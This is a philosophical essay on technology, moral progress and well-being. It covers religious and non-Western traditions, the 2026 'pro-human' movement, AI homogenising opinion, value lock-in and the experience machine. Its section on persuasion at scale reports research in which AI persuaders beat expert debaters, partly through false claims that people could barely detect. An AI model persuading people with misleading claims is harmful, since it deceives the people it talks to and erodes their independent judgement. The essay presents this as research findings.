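The Catholic view of work starts from the worker. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II held that the person who does the work matters more than what it produces. A cabinetmaker who now watches a machine build cabinets may produce ten times as much, but on this view her work has probably become worse. In *Laudato Si'* (2015), Pope Francis wrote that technological progress should not increasingly replace human work. *Antiqua et Nova* adds that AI often makes workers keep up with machines, although its makers had promised to relieve them of dull tasks.

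Francis also denied that technology is neutral. Salon states the familiar opposing view that AI, like rockets and medicines, "is just a tool" whose value depends on who uses it and how. Francis disagreed for two reasons. First, tools shape the conditions in which everyone lives, usually in ways that suit powerful groups. A man who never buys a car still has to live in a city that planners built for drivers. Second, tools encourage a habit of treating whatever exists as material to control, which Francis called the "technocratic paradigm" and which strongly resembles what Heidegger described. Both reasons imply that asking how people use an invention is not enough, since people have already made choices in designing it and in building a society around it. Neither implies that technology is bad.

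The teaching on limits is harder to apply. Francis warned in his 2024 World Day of Peace message on AI that people who try to overcome every limit through technology risk losing control of themselves. Yet the Church has run hospitals for centuries and does not tell people to accept a disease that a doctor can cure. It could welcome most of the medicine in Amodei's compressed century. It is less obvious whether the Church should welcome a lifespan of 150 years, and a warning about limits does not settle the question. In practice, the Church judges a technique by whether it respects the people involved. For example, it objects to discarding human embryos because it thinks they already have human dignity, not because medicine has passed a natural limit.

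Catholic teaching accepts that progress is real. Paul VI wrote in 1967 that real development has to benefit every person and the whole of each person, including her spiritual life. Francis concluded that growth which fails to leave a better world and a higher quality of life "cannot be considered progress". Crawford's techno-humanism also judges technology by whether it serves human life, so the two sides mostly disagree about what a human life needs. *Antiqua et Nova* accepts many uses of AI, including in diagnosis, teaching, farming and scientific research, as long as it assists the people who do this work and does not replace them.

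### Confucian, Buddhist, Ubuntu and Andean accounts

Confucians, like Catholics, think that relationships make people who they are. They believe that someone becomes a full person by living well in particular roles, such as daughter, teacher or friend. Pak-Hang Wong, a philosopher of technology, draws on Confucian sources in *Dao, Harmony and Personhood* (2012) and proposes asking whether a technology helps people to fulfil their roles and live in harmony. People can live in harmony in this sense without agreeing. The classical comparison is with a soup, in which the cook balances ingredients that remain different.

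A care robot might keep an old man clean, safe and entertained, with his consent and without violating his rights. A Confucian would still want to know whether the man's son can be a good son to him with the robot in the house. In *Rituals and Machines* (2019), Wong responds to Vallor's worry about moral deskilling by recommending ritual, which for Confucians includes everyday courtesies as well as ceremonies. If the son always brings his father tea and sits with him while he drinks it, he keeps practising respect even though the robot does the physical work. This is more practical than most advice about virtue, but a ritual can become an empty habit.

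Confucians and Catholics agree that family is important and that people have duties they did not choose. They disagree about where a person's standing comes from. Catholics think God gives it fully and equally to everyone, while Confucians tend to think people achieve personhood through cultivation. The Confucian ideal of harmony also does not require a creator.

For Buddhists, suffering arises from craving, and getting what one craves brings only brief relief. On this view, a video feed that learns what keeps someone watching harms her even when she enjoys each video, because it strengthens her craving. Soraj Hongladarom, a philosopher at Chulalongkorn University, takes a broader Buddhist view in *The Ethics of AI and Robotics* (2020), judging technology by whether it reduces suffering and expresses compassion. He thinks its makers need to cultivate these qualities in themselves as well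 as follow rules.

Nearly all of that advice is compatible with Catholic teaching. But Buddhists deny that anyone has a lasting self, while Catholics believe that each person has an immortal soul. This difference affects what the two traditions can say about machines. Hongladarom does not think there is a human essence that AI must lack, so he can propose enlightenment, combining technical skill with compassion, as an ideal for machines too. *Antiqua et Nova* firmly distinguishes people from AI, which it treats as a human product.

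*Ubuntu*, an ethical tradition of southern Africa, holds that a person is a person through other people. Sabelo Mhlambi, a computer scientist, draws on it in *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020). He argues that AI inherited a Western picture of the person as a separate, rational individual, and that colonial governments had used the same picture to rank some peoples below others. He thinks this picture helps explain why AI systems sort people by their data and concentrate wealth and power in a few companies. When a bank uses AI to approve loans, people usually ask whether the system treats individual applicants fairly. Under Mhlambi's approach, they would also ask how it affects the neighbourhood and whether the people who live there had any say in it.

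Ubuntu shares the Catholic concern for solidarity and the common good. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti took the relational idea further, arguing that personhood is something people grow into and can fail at. A Catholic would have to reject this, because it seems to leave infants as less than full persons. (Other African philosophers reject it too.)

*Buen vivir*, or "living well", comes from Indigenous thought in the Andes, where the Quechua phrase is *sumak kawsay*. Ecuador wrote it into its constitution in 2008, together with legal rights for nature. Eduardo Gudynas, a Uruguayan ecologist, explains in *Buen Vivir* (2011) that its supporters reject the idea that development is a single path on which rich countries are ahead. They believe people live well as members of a community that includes rivers, animals and land. On this view, an account of what AI does for a good life has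 to include the places that supply its metals and cool its data centres. Pope Francis praised *buen vivir* in 2020, and his teaching also ties care for people to care for nature. He did not make nature a member of the community with its own rights, since Catholic teaching holds that nature is God's creation and that human beings look after it.

Ecuador kept pumping oil after adopting its 2008 constitution, so a constitution alone does not make a country live this way. The other traditions have not been enough by themselves either. Confucian ideas about harmony did not keep East Asian countries from industrialising very fast, and many of their citizens welcomed it.

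### The humanist opposition of 2026

In March 2026, a coalition of religious groups, trade unions, conservative media figures and progressive campaigners issued a declaration of principles on AI. Hardin (2026) announced it in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, and described it as defining a growing "pro-human" movement. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, both spoke at a later Pro-Human Assembly in Washington.

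Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and writer who attended the assembly, has three children, aged five, three and three months. In *How do I tell my kids about AI?*, he describes how hard it is to know what to tell them just as they begin to be good at things that AI can do better. His eldest draws constantly, inventing worlds and characters. Hoel wants children to meet human inventions in roughly the order humanity did, starting with objects and pictures, then speech, stories and books, and finally AI. He admits that the biological theory that inspired this idea is mostly wrong. MacIntyre's example of the chess-playing child suggests a better defence, which is that children need time to learn what is good about drawing before someone shows them an easier way to get a picture.

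In *Against AI*, the critic Dan Chiasson (2026) applies a similar thought to writing. Faced with Google's offer to "Help Me Write", he says he now feels he must actively preserve thinking as the medium that language comes from. In Borgmann's terms, the offer presents the essay as a commodity and the thinking as machinery, but for Chiasson the thinking was much of the point of writing.

Some of the clearest reasoning of this kind comes from Haredi rabbis, who belong to a strict branch of Orthodox Judaism. The Nation's *The Jewish Case Against AI* describes a meeting in Lakewood, New Jersey, where a group of them planned a communal fast against AI. They worried about blasphemy and pornography, but they also argued that interpreting the Torah is communal and requires *ameilut*, or toil, and that if a machine produced a flawless commentary, nobody would have studied. Other Haredim mocked the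 attempted ban and said that AI has kosher uses. Their disagreement is some evidence against Ellul, because these communities still debate whether to adopt a technology.

Many opponents are more worried about power. In a Salon interview, the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow borrows the term "centaur" for a person assisted by a machine, and calls gig workers "reverse centaurs" because the machine is in charge. Vanden Heuvel doubts that workers who lose their jobs to AI will get more help than car and textile workers did before them. In an interview with Hedges in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the historian Jill Lepore objects to technology companies running AI without public oversight. She also says that some of their leaders talk casually about cutting people's ties to each other, their communities and the planet.

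The movement can hold these people together while they oppose the same companies. If the workers took over the companies and shared the profits fairly, much of Doctorow's complaint would disappear, but the rabbis and Chiasson would still object because the machines would still do people's studying for them. Polls don't show which complaint most people share. Salon cites a Pew survey in which 16 per cent of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40 per cent expected it to be bad, but those who expected it to be bad may fear for their wages, their safety or their children's drawings.

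### Were the old ways so good?

Borgmann's example of the family around the hearth is easy to criticize. The World Health Organization estimates that smoke from household fires and simple stoves killed about 3.2 million people in 2020, mostly in poor countries, where women usually do the cooking. Keeping a hearth also meant getting up in the cold to light the fire. Philosophers who praise such work have seldom had to do it every day, and many of the dullest jobs traditionally fell to wives and servants. Women have also long been told to obey in Confucian roles and Catholic families.

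Historical evidence complicates the claim that devices freed women, however. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that stoves and other industrial goods relieved men and children first, by ending jobs such as chopping wood, while mothers kept working and faced higher standards of cooking and cleanliness. Joann Vanek (1974) found that American housewives without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. This evidence supports Borgmann's claim that a device changes how a household lives as well as how warm it is, but it does not show that the old household was fair.

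Defenders can concede all this and still say that a worthwhile change may involve a loss. A family that installs central heating is right to do so, but may find ten years later that its members spend every evening in separate rooms. Defenders can also say that most critics of AI want to protect things people value now, like drawing or studying together, rather than return to heating with wood fires.

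A capability theorist would say that the good can survive as an option. A family with a heated home can still light a fire on Sundays, much as Sen's rich man can choose to fast, and so has the best of both. Borgmann doubts this, because a fire that nobody needs is a decoration, and the child who fetches the logs knows that it would make no difference if she refused. He seems right about the child, but many shared goods, such as singing in a choir, have never depended on physical need.

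### Is technology one thing?

Heidegger is the clearest example of what goes wrong when a philosopher looks for the essence of all technology. In a 1949 lecture, he said that mechanised agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. He had joined the Nazi party in 1933, which makes the remark uglier, but it would be a bad argument from anyone, because it leaves out nearly everything that matters about farming and mass murder.

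Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher at Simon Fraser University in Canada, makes a more general objection in *Questioning Technology* (1999). He argues that Heidegger and Borgmann mistake the engineer's view of a technology for the technology itself, overlooking what its users make of it. The French government distributed Minitel terminals in the 1980s to deliver a commodity, information such as telephone listings, to households. Users turned the network into something its planners had not intended, a way to meet people and exchange messages, often flirtatious ones.

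Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher, agrees that technology is not neutral but insists that we have to study its effects case by case. An ultrasound scan, for instance, shows parents their child before birth, but it also means they may have to decide what to do about a diagnosis. In *What Things Do* (2005), he answers Borgmann with the example of a modern heater, designed by Sven Adolph, that does some of what a hearth did. People can rearrange the ceramic shells around its heating element to direct the warmth, so those sitting round it have to pay attention to it and to one another.

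This is a good reply to anyone who thinks devices must isolate people, and Borgmann's defenders should accept it. They can still ask why shops sell so many ordinary radiators and so few of Adolph's. They can also defend the device paradigm as a claim about what companies tend to make and customers tend to buy, which can be tested against evidence. Feenberg's hope also depends on users being able to change the technology they are given. Minitel's users could do that by using it to talk to each other. Someone who dislikes how an AI system writes can ask it to write differently, but the company that owns it usually decides how it works and can alter it overnight.

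### Do the arguments need religion?

Leo's case begins with God, but many of the people he wants to persuade do not believe in God. They also cannot draw on every tradition at once, because the Buddhist view that the self is an illusion contradicts the belief that it has an immortal soul. If a government restricted AI on the grounds that AI offends against the image of God, atheists could fairly object that the law rested on a doctrine they had no reason to accept.

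Much of the argument does not depend on the doctrine. Secular people also think that a worker is more than her output, and Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes affiliation, play and concern for other species. MacIntyre's account of chess and Borgmann's account of heating do not mention God, although both men were Catholics. Humanists UK proposed the Luxembourg Declaration on AI and human values at the 2025 assembly of Humanists International, and International Policy Digest calls the declaration "a moral intervention". A conclusion deserves to be taken more seriously when people who reject each other's premises agree on it, at least if they reached it separately.

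The doctrine matters more for the claims about limits. A Catholic can say that life is a gift, so people should be wary of trying to control all of it. The American philosopher Michael Sandel makes a secular version of this argument in *The Case Against Perfection* (2007). He argues that parents who design their children's talents lose an openness to what they did not choose, and that this openness is part of loving a child. The argument is plausible for children, whom parents have to love as they turn out, but much less persuasive for old age. Someone who does not believe in a giver can reasonably ask why she should regard arthritis as a gift.

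## Moral progress, its sceptics, and the risk of fixed values

Catholics, Confucians and secular liberals disagree about a great deal, but hardly any of them now defend slavery, which most of their predecessors accepted. That looks like *moral progress*, an improvement in a society's moral norms, concepts, motives or conduct. Philosophers disagree about what kind of improvement it was and what caused it, and their answers affect what they should expect from AI. For example, if moral progress comes mostly from protest, a machine that helped people reason more impartially would do little to advance it.

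Several of them test their theories on British abolition. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed an act to end slavery in most of the empire, after decades of petitions, sugar boycotts and revolts by enslaved people in the Caribbean. It paid £20 million in compensation to the owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved.

### Discovering moral truths

Moral realists think there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone believes, so people can discover that slavery is wrong much as they discovered that the earth moves. The utilitarian Peter Singer thinks the central truth is that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration. In his view, evolution gave people a bias towards their own group, but they can overcome it by reasoning. If a slave trader is asked why his pain matters more than that of the man chained in his hold, he can only answer that it is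 his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Singer credits this kind of reasoning with much of the move away from racism, sexism and other tribal attitudes.

Torture, slavery, capital punishment and colonial rule have all declined over the past few centuries. Michael Huemer thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are true and people are gradually recognising them. But liberal states also became rich and powerful, and their values may have spread through trade and conquest whether or not they were true.

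Thomas Nagel argues in *Moral Feelings, Moral Reality, and Moral Progress* (2023) that people discover some moral truths but develop others over time. The case against slavery was always available to anyone who resented being dominated and could see that other people had the same reason to resent it. But he thinks no feudal peasant, however good at reasoning, could have grasped the argument for freedom of religion, because it depends on modern ideas about the individual and the state.

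If the case against slavery was always available, it is odd that people took so long to act on it. Aristotle knew of people who called slavery contrary to nature, and he argued against them. Kwame Anthony Appiah claims in *The Honor Code* (2010) that many Britons thought the slave trade wrong long before they abolished it, and that a sense of national shame finally moved them to act. A realist can fairly reply that people may discover a moral truth without acting on it, but then discovery explains only part of why abolition happened.

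### Solving shared problems

Philip Kitcher describes progress as getting away from problems, and his account does not require moral truths that exist before anyone finds them. He thinks morality began as a social technology. Early humans lived in small bands that needed to stay together, and rules helped with what he calls "altruism failures", when members ignored one another's wishes. To find out whether a practice is a problem and what would solve it, he imagines a conversation among everyone the practice affects, all of them well informed and sympathetic to one another. They would reject slavery, because the enslaved would never agree to it.

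The planters had no intention of holding such a conversation. Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thinks this is typical. She argues that people with unaccountable power tend to become blind to the wrongs they do, and that better arguments seldom change their minds because they use their intelligence to defend what they already have. She concludes from the history of British abolition that only social movements, and sometimes violent resistance, make them reconsider. Tens of thousands of enslaved people rose in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act less than two years later.

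Rahel Jaeggi treats progress as a learning process. A society learns when it works out why its old arrangements have broken down and becomes better able to deal with the next problem. It regresses when it blocks that kind of learning, for example by blaming outsiders for a crisis of its own making. This lets her judge a change without knowing where history ought to end up. If Britain had given up slavery only because sugar was no longer profitable, it would have changed without learning much. In fact, abolitionists did come to see why nobody may own another person, but planters soon replaced slaves with indentured labourers from India on harsh contracts.

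In *On Progress*, Wilkinson (2025) rejects both Kitcher's and Jaeggi's accounts, partly because he finds their standard of improvement indeterminate. A secret police force also solves problems and learns from its mistakes. Jaeggi can answer that it does so by stopping everyone else from learning. That seems right, but it shows that she cares about who gets to learn as well as how much is learned.

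### Security and inclusion

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), doubt that moral progress is only one kind of thing. They list nine types, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. People comply better with valid moral norms.
2. They acquire better moral concepts, such as that of a human right.
3. They understand the virtues better, for instance by no longer thinking that honour requires duels.
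4. They act from better motives.
5. They reason better about moral questions.
6. They stop condemning things that were never wrong, such as homosexuality.
7. They start condemning things they should never have allowed, such as rape within marriage.
8. They understand better who has moral standing.
9. They understand better what morality is.

A society can progress in one of these ways but not in another. Many people now believe that animals' interests matter but still buy meat from factory farms. Abolition involved several types of progress at once. Britons came to see Africans as people with rights and to condemn the slave trade, which had been respectable, though smugglers kept carrying captives across the Atlantic for decades.

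Buchanan and Powell are most interested in *inclusion*, the extension of moral concern to people outside one's own group. Some conservatives think evolution has fixed the limits of inclusion by making humans loyal to their own tribe. Buchanan and Powell reply that early humans also traded, married and formed alliances with outsiders, so the loyalty that evolved was flexible. People side with their own group against strangers when they feel threatened and can be more generous when they feel safe. By the late eighteenth century, for example, Britain was richer and more secure than before, and it had a free press in which abolitionists could make their case.

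This helps explain why the British public was willing to listen, but not why the planters of the American South, who were also rich and fairly safe, went to war to keep their slaves. In the colony that became Haiti, enslaved people with no security at all freed themselves by force decades before Parliament acted. Security may make the powerful more willing to include others, but somebody still has to demand that they do.

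### The case against moral progress

Walter Benjamin, a German Jewish critic, wrote his last reflections on history in 1940, shortly before he died fleeing the Nazis. He imagined an angel who faces the past and sees a single catastrophe piling up wreckage where we see a chain of events. The angel would like to stop and help, but a storm blows him backwards into the future, and Benjamin writes that "this storm is what we call progress." He is complaining partly on behalf of the dead, since calling abolition a step forward does nothing for the millions who died enslaved. Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer's *Dialectic of Enlightenment* went further. It described the rise of science and capitalism as a regression, in which mass entertainment keeps people from noticing how little freedom they have.

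In *The End of Progress* (2016), the American critical theorist Amy Allen objects to how the idea of moral progress has been used. John Stuart Mill, a defender of liberty, thought despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" as long as it improved them. Even abolition helped justify colonial rule. Leopold II of Belgium won support for his rule over the Congo partly by promising to suppress slave trading there, and then ran the colony on forced labour. Allen rejects the belief that European history is a course of learning that other peoples have yet to complete, though she still hopes for a better future. She asks Europeans to become less certain of their standards by examining how they came to hold them.

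The British philosopher John Gray grants that moral gains are real but denies that they accumulate. In science, each generation starts where the last one stopped, as when an engineer uses Newton's laws without repeating Newton's struggles, but moral gains depend on habits and institutions that a single generation can lose. In *Heresies* (2004), he points to torture, which liberal states had supposedly abandoned until the United States revived it after the attacks of 2001. Slavery fits his argument too, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions to work in camps long after both countries had abolished serfdom.

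Defenders of progress often reply that calling something a regression already assumes a standard of progress. If the return of torture was a regression, then the ban on it was an improvement. This is a good answer to anyone who denies that the idea of moral improvement makes sense. It is a much weaker answer to Gray, who accepts that the ban was an improvement and denies only that such improvements last, or to Allen, who asks who gets to apply the standard to whom. It also fails against a consistent relativist such as Jesse Prinz. He describes the end of slavery as a conversion to new values, which may have improved people's well-being but was not *moral* progress. He would have to say that a conversion back would not be moral regress either, which few people who think about what slavery was can accept.

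### What AI might add

If Singer is right that bias is the main obstacle, people might benefit from an impartial adviser. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed a system that would tell a person what her own principles imply, without the influence of her prejudices. People already seem willing to listen to such advice. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated ethical advice from the AI model GPT-4o as slightly more moral and trustworthy than advice from Appiah's New York Times column. But approval is poor evidence of moral truth. The merchants of Liverpool in 1780 would have approved of an adviser who told them there was nothing wrong with the slave trade, and a system trained on what people had written by then might well have given them the same advice.

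Kitcher would hope for better conversations. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues had small groups in Britain write down their opinions on a political question. An AI system drafted a statement for each group and revised it in response to members' criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. Such a system could let far more people take part in a discussion than a human chairman could manage. Anderson would ask who was missing from the group, and she might also worry that a statement everyone can sign leaves out the complaint that should have disturbed them most.

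If Buchanan and Powell are right, AI could help moral progress without giving advice, by making people richer and safer. It would do the opposite if it took away people's jobs and left them frightened, because frightened people tend to care about fewer others.

### Uniform opinion

In all these accounts, moral progress requires somebody to disagree with the majority. In the early eighteenth century, opposition to slavery was an eccentric opinion, associated mainly with a few Quakers. It might have remained eccentric if everyone had asked the same adviser what to think.

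*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays that people had written for 195 New York Times debates with essays by five leading AI models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended maintaining basic hygiene but not pursuing sterility. Of the nine human writers, one discussed the search for the sacred in religious purification, and another wrote that grace comes from accepting life's mess.

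The models did better when the researchers asked them for a wide range of views. Together they produced 98.1 per cent of the arguments made by several people, but only 67.8 per cent of those made by just one. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since newspaper editors presumably invite contributors who will disagree. Still, the models tended to miss arguments that few people make, and the case for abolition was once such an argument.

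There is less evidence about what people believe than about what models write. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes controlled studies in which people who wrote with an AI model produced essays more like one another's. In one of them, the model's ideas improved each writer's story but made the stories more alike. The paper also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which the style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same, so people's writing styles may converge even if their views do not. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) criticises most earlier studies for comparing writing by AI alone with writing by people alone, which reveals little about what happens when they work together.

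There is some direct evidence that AI can change people's opinions too. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) gave people a writing assistant biased for or against social media, and it shifted both what they wrote and the views they reported afterwards. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) argues that using AI can change the conclusions scientists draw, and that AI-written peer reviews already affect the criteria that reviewers apply to all papers, including those written without AI.

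Each person may have good reason to use the same assistant as everyone else, even if everyone is worse off as a result. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models this problem for language, where each writer becomes easier to understand but the population loses variety. It finds that assistants adapted to individual users can preserve diversity under some conditions. This remedy is doubtful for moral opinions, because an assistant that adapts to a slaveholder may just agree with him.

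### Persuasion at scale

People could also use AI to change others' opinions deliberately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In the first, each person rated a British policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more.

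The researchers then coached the debaters by letting them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap closed when the researchers made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait a minute and a half before sending them, as the debaters did. At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders had misled them.

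In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no lasting effect on donations. So one conversation seems to have little lasting effect, at least among paid volunteers talking to strangers. But many people now talk to AI systems every day, and nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

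If Appiah is right about abolition, changing people's opinions was easier than getting them to act. Cheap persuasion might have helped the campaigners, since they had less money than the planters. But suppose both sides had relied on the same AI system, and its maker had decided that abolition was too controversial for it to defend. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, developers could tilt a contest in this way even if everyone had equal access to their systems.

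### Value lock-in

Gray worries that people cannot hold on to their moral gains. AI also raises the opposite worry, that they may hold on to their present values too firmly. *Value lock-in* is a state in which a society's values become very hard to revise. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), part of a series called *Better Futures*, that events this century could bring it about. He expects advanced AI to remove several things that have kept values changing:

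- Institutions drift away from what their founders wanted. A dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, give it control of the army and police, and keep copies of the original to check that later versions had not strayed.
- Rulers die. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a machine, he could have ruled indefinitely and staffed the Politburo with himself.
- Children do not inherit all their parents' values. People will choose the values of the AI systems they create, and may one day choose those of their children.
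- People change their minds. Someone who could edit her own beliefs might make her faith or her politics immune to evidence.

The point about children matters most for moral progress. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and thinks the same may be true of morality. If so, a generation that designed its successors would stop moral progress even without a tyrant. Such a society might look happy. MacAskill expects the subjects of a future dictatorship to support their ruler sincerely, because their makers will have designed them to. Their contentment would be even weaker evidence that their lives were good than the contentment of Sen's widows.

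Lock-in need not be absolute. Under the definition he borrows, it happens when the range of values that powerful people might eventually hold becomes much narrower. If the British of 1700 had possessed this technology, they could have written slavery into a constitution that nobody would ever amend. It would be surprising if people today were the first generation without a comparable mistake.

Much of this depends on technology that does not exist, including AI systems that reliably keep the goals people give them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to an earlier version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that one AI system could suddenly outstrip all others. He also objects that MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to pause change and limit competition between values. This objection is serious because a power able to prevent lock-in may also be able to impose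 it. Some remedies in Forethought's *Better Futures*, such as preventing autocracy and giving major commitments an expiry date, are less open to it.

### The experiments of Qiu and colleagues

Lock-in could also happen without anyone intending it. Developers train AI systems to match people's current preferences, people learn from the systems, and developers then train new systems on what those people say. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers should train AI to follow how values change instead of matching them at one moment. They collected texts from 1221 to 2022 and used them to adapt two language models for each of nine centuries, as rough stand-ins for the people of the time. They then set AI systems three tasks: to keep up with changing values, to predict later ones, and to interact with the stand-ins without holding them back, while each side influenced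 the other's values.

A simple projection of past changes into the future always did worse than either a more complex projection or updating the system every century. The researchers call these results exploratory. Almost all the texts are in English, and the models reflected historical values only weakly, perhaps because they started from modern models already trained on internet text.

A deeper difficulty is that the prediction task gives a system a higher score for resembling the values of later centuries, so in practice it treats later values as better. The researchers say they avoided assuming any direction of progress in order to stay neutral, but Benjamin and Gray would deny that favouring later values is neutral. A system trained only on European texts up to 1900 might have predicted ever larger empires.

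In Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, the researchers turned to the feedback itself. Suppose many people are trying to estimate some quantity, and each keeps making her own noisy measurements. Each also tells an AI system what she believes. The system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and she takes the report as independent evidence, although it already contains her own opinion. She has now counted her evidence twice. She tells the system her new, more confident belief, and it goes round again. The group ends up certain of something false if

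*n* × *a* × *b* > 1

where *n* is the number of users, *a* is how much weight the system gives to each user's belief, and *b* is how much weight each user gives to the system's. A weight of 1 means treating a belief as exactly as reliable as it claims to be. With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25 and everyone eventually finds the truth. With both at 0.2 it is 4, and early errors grow faster than new measurements can correct them.

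Having millions of users does not necessarily put the leading systems past the threshold, because the weights may shrink as the number of users grows and each person's opinion counts for less. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users. Because it describes people estimating a fact, a realist like Singer might accept it as a picture of moral error, but Kitcher does not think there is an independent quantity to estimate.

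To see how feedback might affect opinions, the researchers used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority with access to all their views. On each of four controversial topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the group's views converged near one extreme. Real people might be harder to sway, because the simulated people were instructed to consult the authority and trust it to a set degree, and they received no new evidence between rounds.

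The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations between users and versions of ChatGPT over about a year starting in 2023. The researchers extracted the concepts that users mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas as leaves and broad categories higher up. A set of concepts counts as diverse if two picked at random usually share only a very broad category. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when a new version replaced an old one.

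When Qiu and colleagues followed the heaviest users individually, all six tests linked new versions to less diversity, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary, since something else may have changed on the same dates. The measure also tracks what people talk about more than what they think. Two users who both ask about abortion may hold opposite views, and a population could discuss fewer topics while disagreeing about them just as strongly. A better test would randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and follow their opinions for months. The companies that run the chatbots are in the best position to do this.

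## Whether experiences and relationships must be real

In the future dictatorship that MacAskill describes, the subjects are content because their makers designed them to be. A hedonist may fear such a society for many reasons, but if its people feel good from birth to death, she has to say their lives go well for them. The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised his experience machine thought experiment in 1974 to show that such a life lacks something. AI companions have since made a small part of that machine real.

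### The experience machine

Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experience you want. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and you would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend. You would not remember plugging in. Your friends could have machines too, so nobody would need you to stay behind. Nozick thought most people would refuse. He said they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and he thought a man in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, he said the machine would confine them to a reality that people had made.

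Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, break the argument against hedonism into premises. It goes roughly like this:

1. If hedonism is true, only how a life feels from the inside affects how well it goes for the person living it.
2. Life in the machine would feel better than ordinary life.
3. So if hedonism is true, life in the machine would be better for you.
4. The vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality, even when told to ignore their duties to others.
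5. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
6. The best explanation of *that* is that contact with reality really is good for people.
7. So hedonism is probably false.

The argument needs the sixth premise because many people value things that do them no good, so the fact that people value something does not show that it is valuable.

The argument threatens every theory on which only a person's mental states matter to her well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this includes the view that a life goes well as long as the person *believes* she is getting what she wants. The usual desire theory seems safer because it counts only desires that are actually satisfied, but it still implies that the machine would be good for the few people who want to plug in. Objective list theorists and perfectionists avoid this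 problem, since someone in the machine has no friends and exercises hardly any of her abilities.

### How hedonists reply

Hedonists say that people may refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine for reasons unrelated to the value of reality. Some don't trust the machine. When the philosopher Dan Weijers surveyed people about the case, about a third of those who refused had ignored one of its conditions, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others can't put their duties aside. Guido Löhr put versions of the case to philosophers, who might be expected to accept its conditions, and one of them objected that a girlfriend would be sad. People also tend to prefer whatever they already have, which psychologists call *status quo bias*, and Nozick asks them to give up their current lives.

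The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends a different reply, which accepts that the intuition is strong and explains why people have it. People enjoy their pursuits most when they care about them for their own sake, so a hedonist should expect people to value real friends and projects that way, and be glad that they do, whether or not they are right to do so. This reply is ingenious, but it proves less than it seems to, because the hedonist also relies on an intuition, that pleasure is good for people. She needs a reason to trust that intuition after explaining the other one away.

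### Asking people who are already inside

Felipe De Brigard tested for status quo bias in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by reversing the choice. He asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place in an experience machine, and to choose whether to stay or unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54 per cent of the students who heard nothing about their real life chose to return to it, compared with 13 per cent of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum security jail and 50 per cent of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

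If people cared about reality as much as Nozick thought, far more should have left, especially for Monaco. De Brigard concluded that they were attached to the life they knew, real or not. But each group had only 24 students, according to Weijers (2018) in *Experience Machine Experiments*, so the difference between the 54 per cent and the 50 per cent is a single student. Summaries that quote only the 13 per cent are also misleading, because preferring a pleasant illusion to prison is weak evidence about the value of reality.

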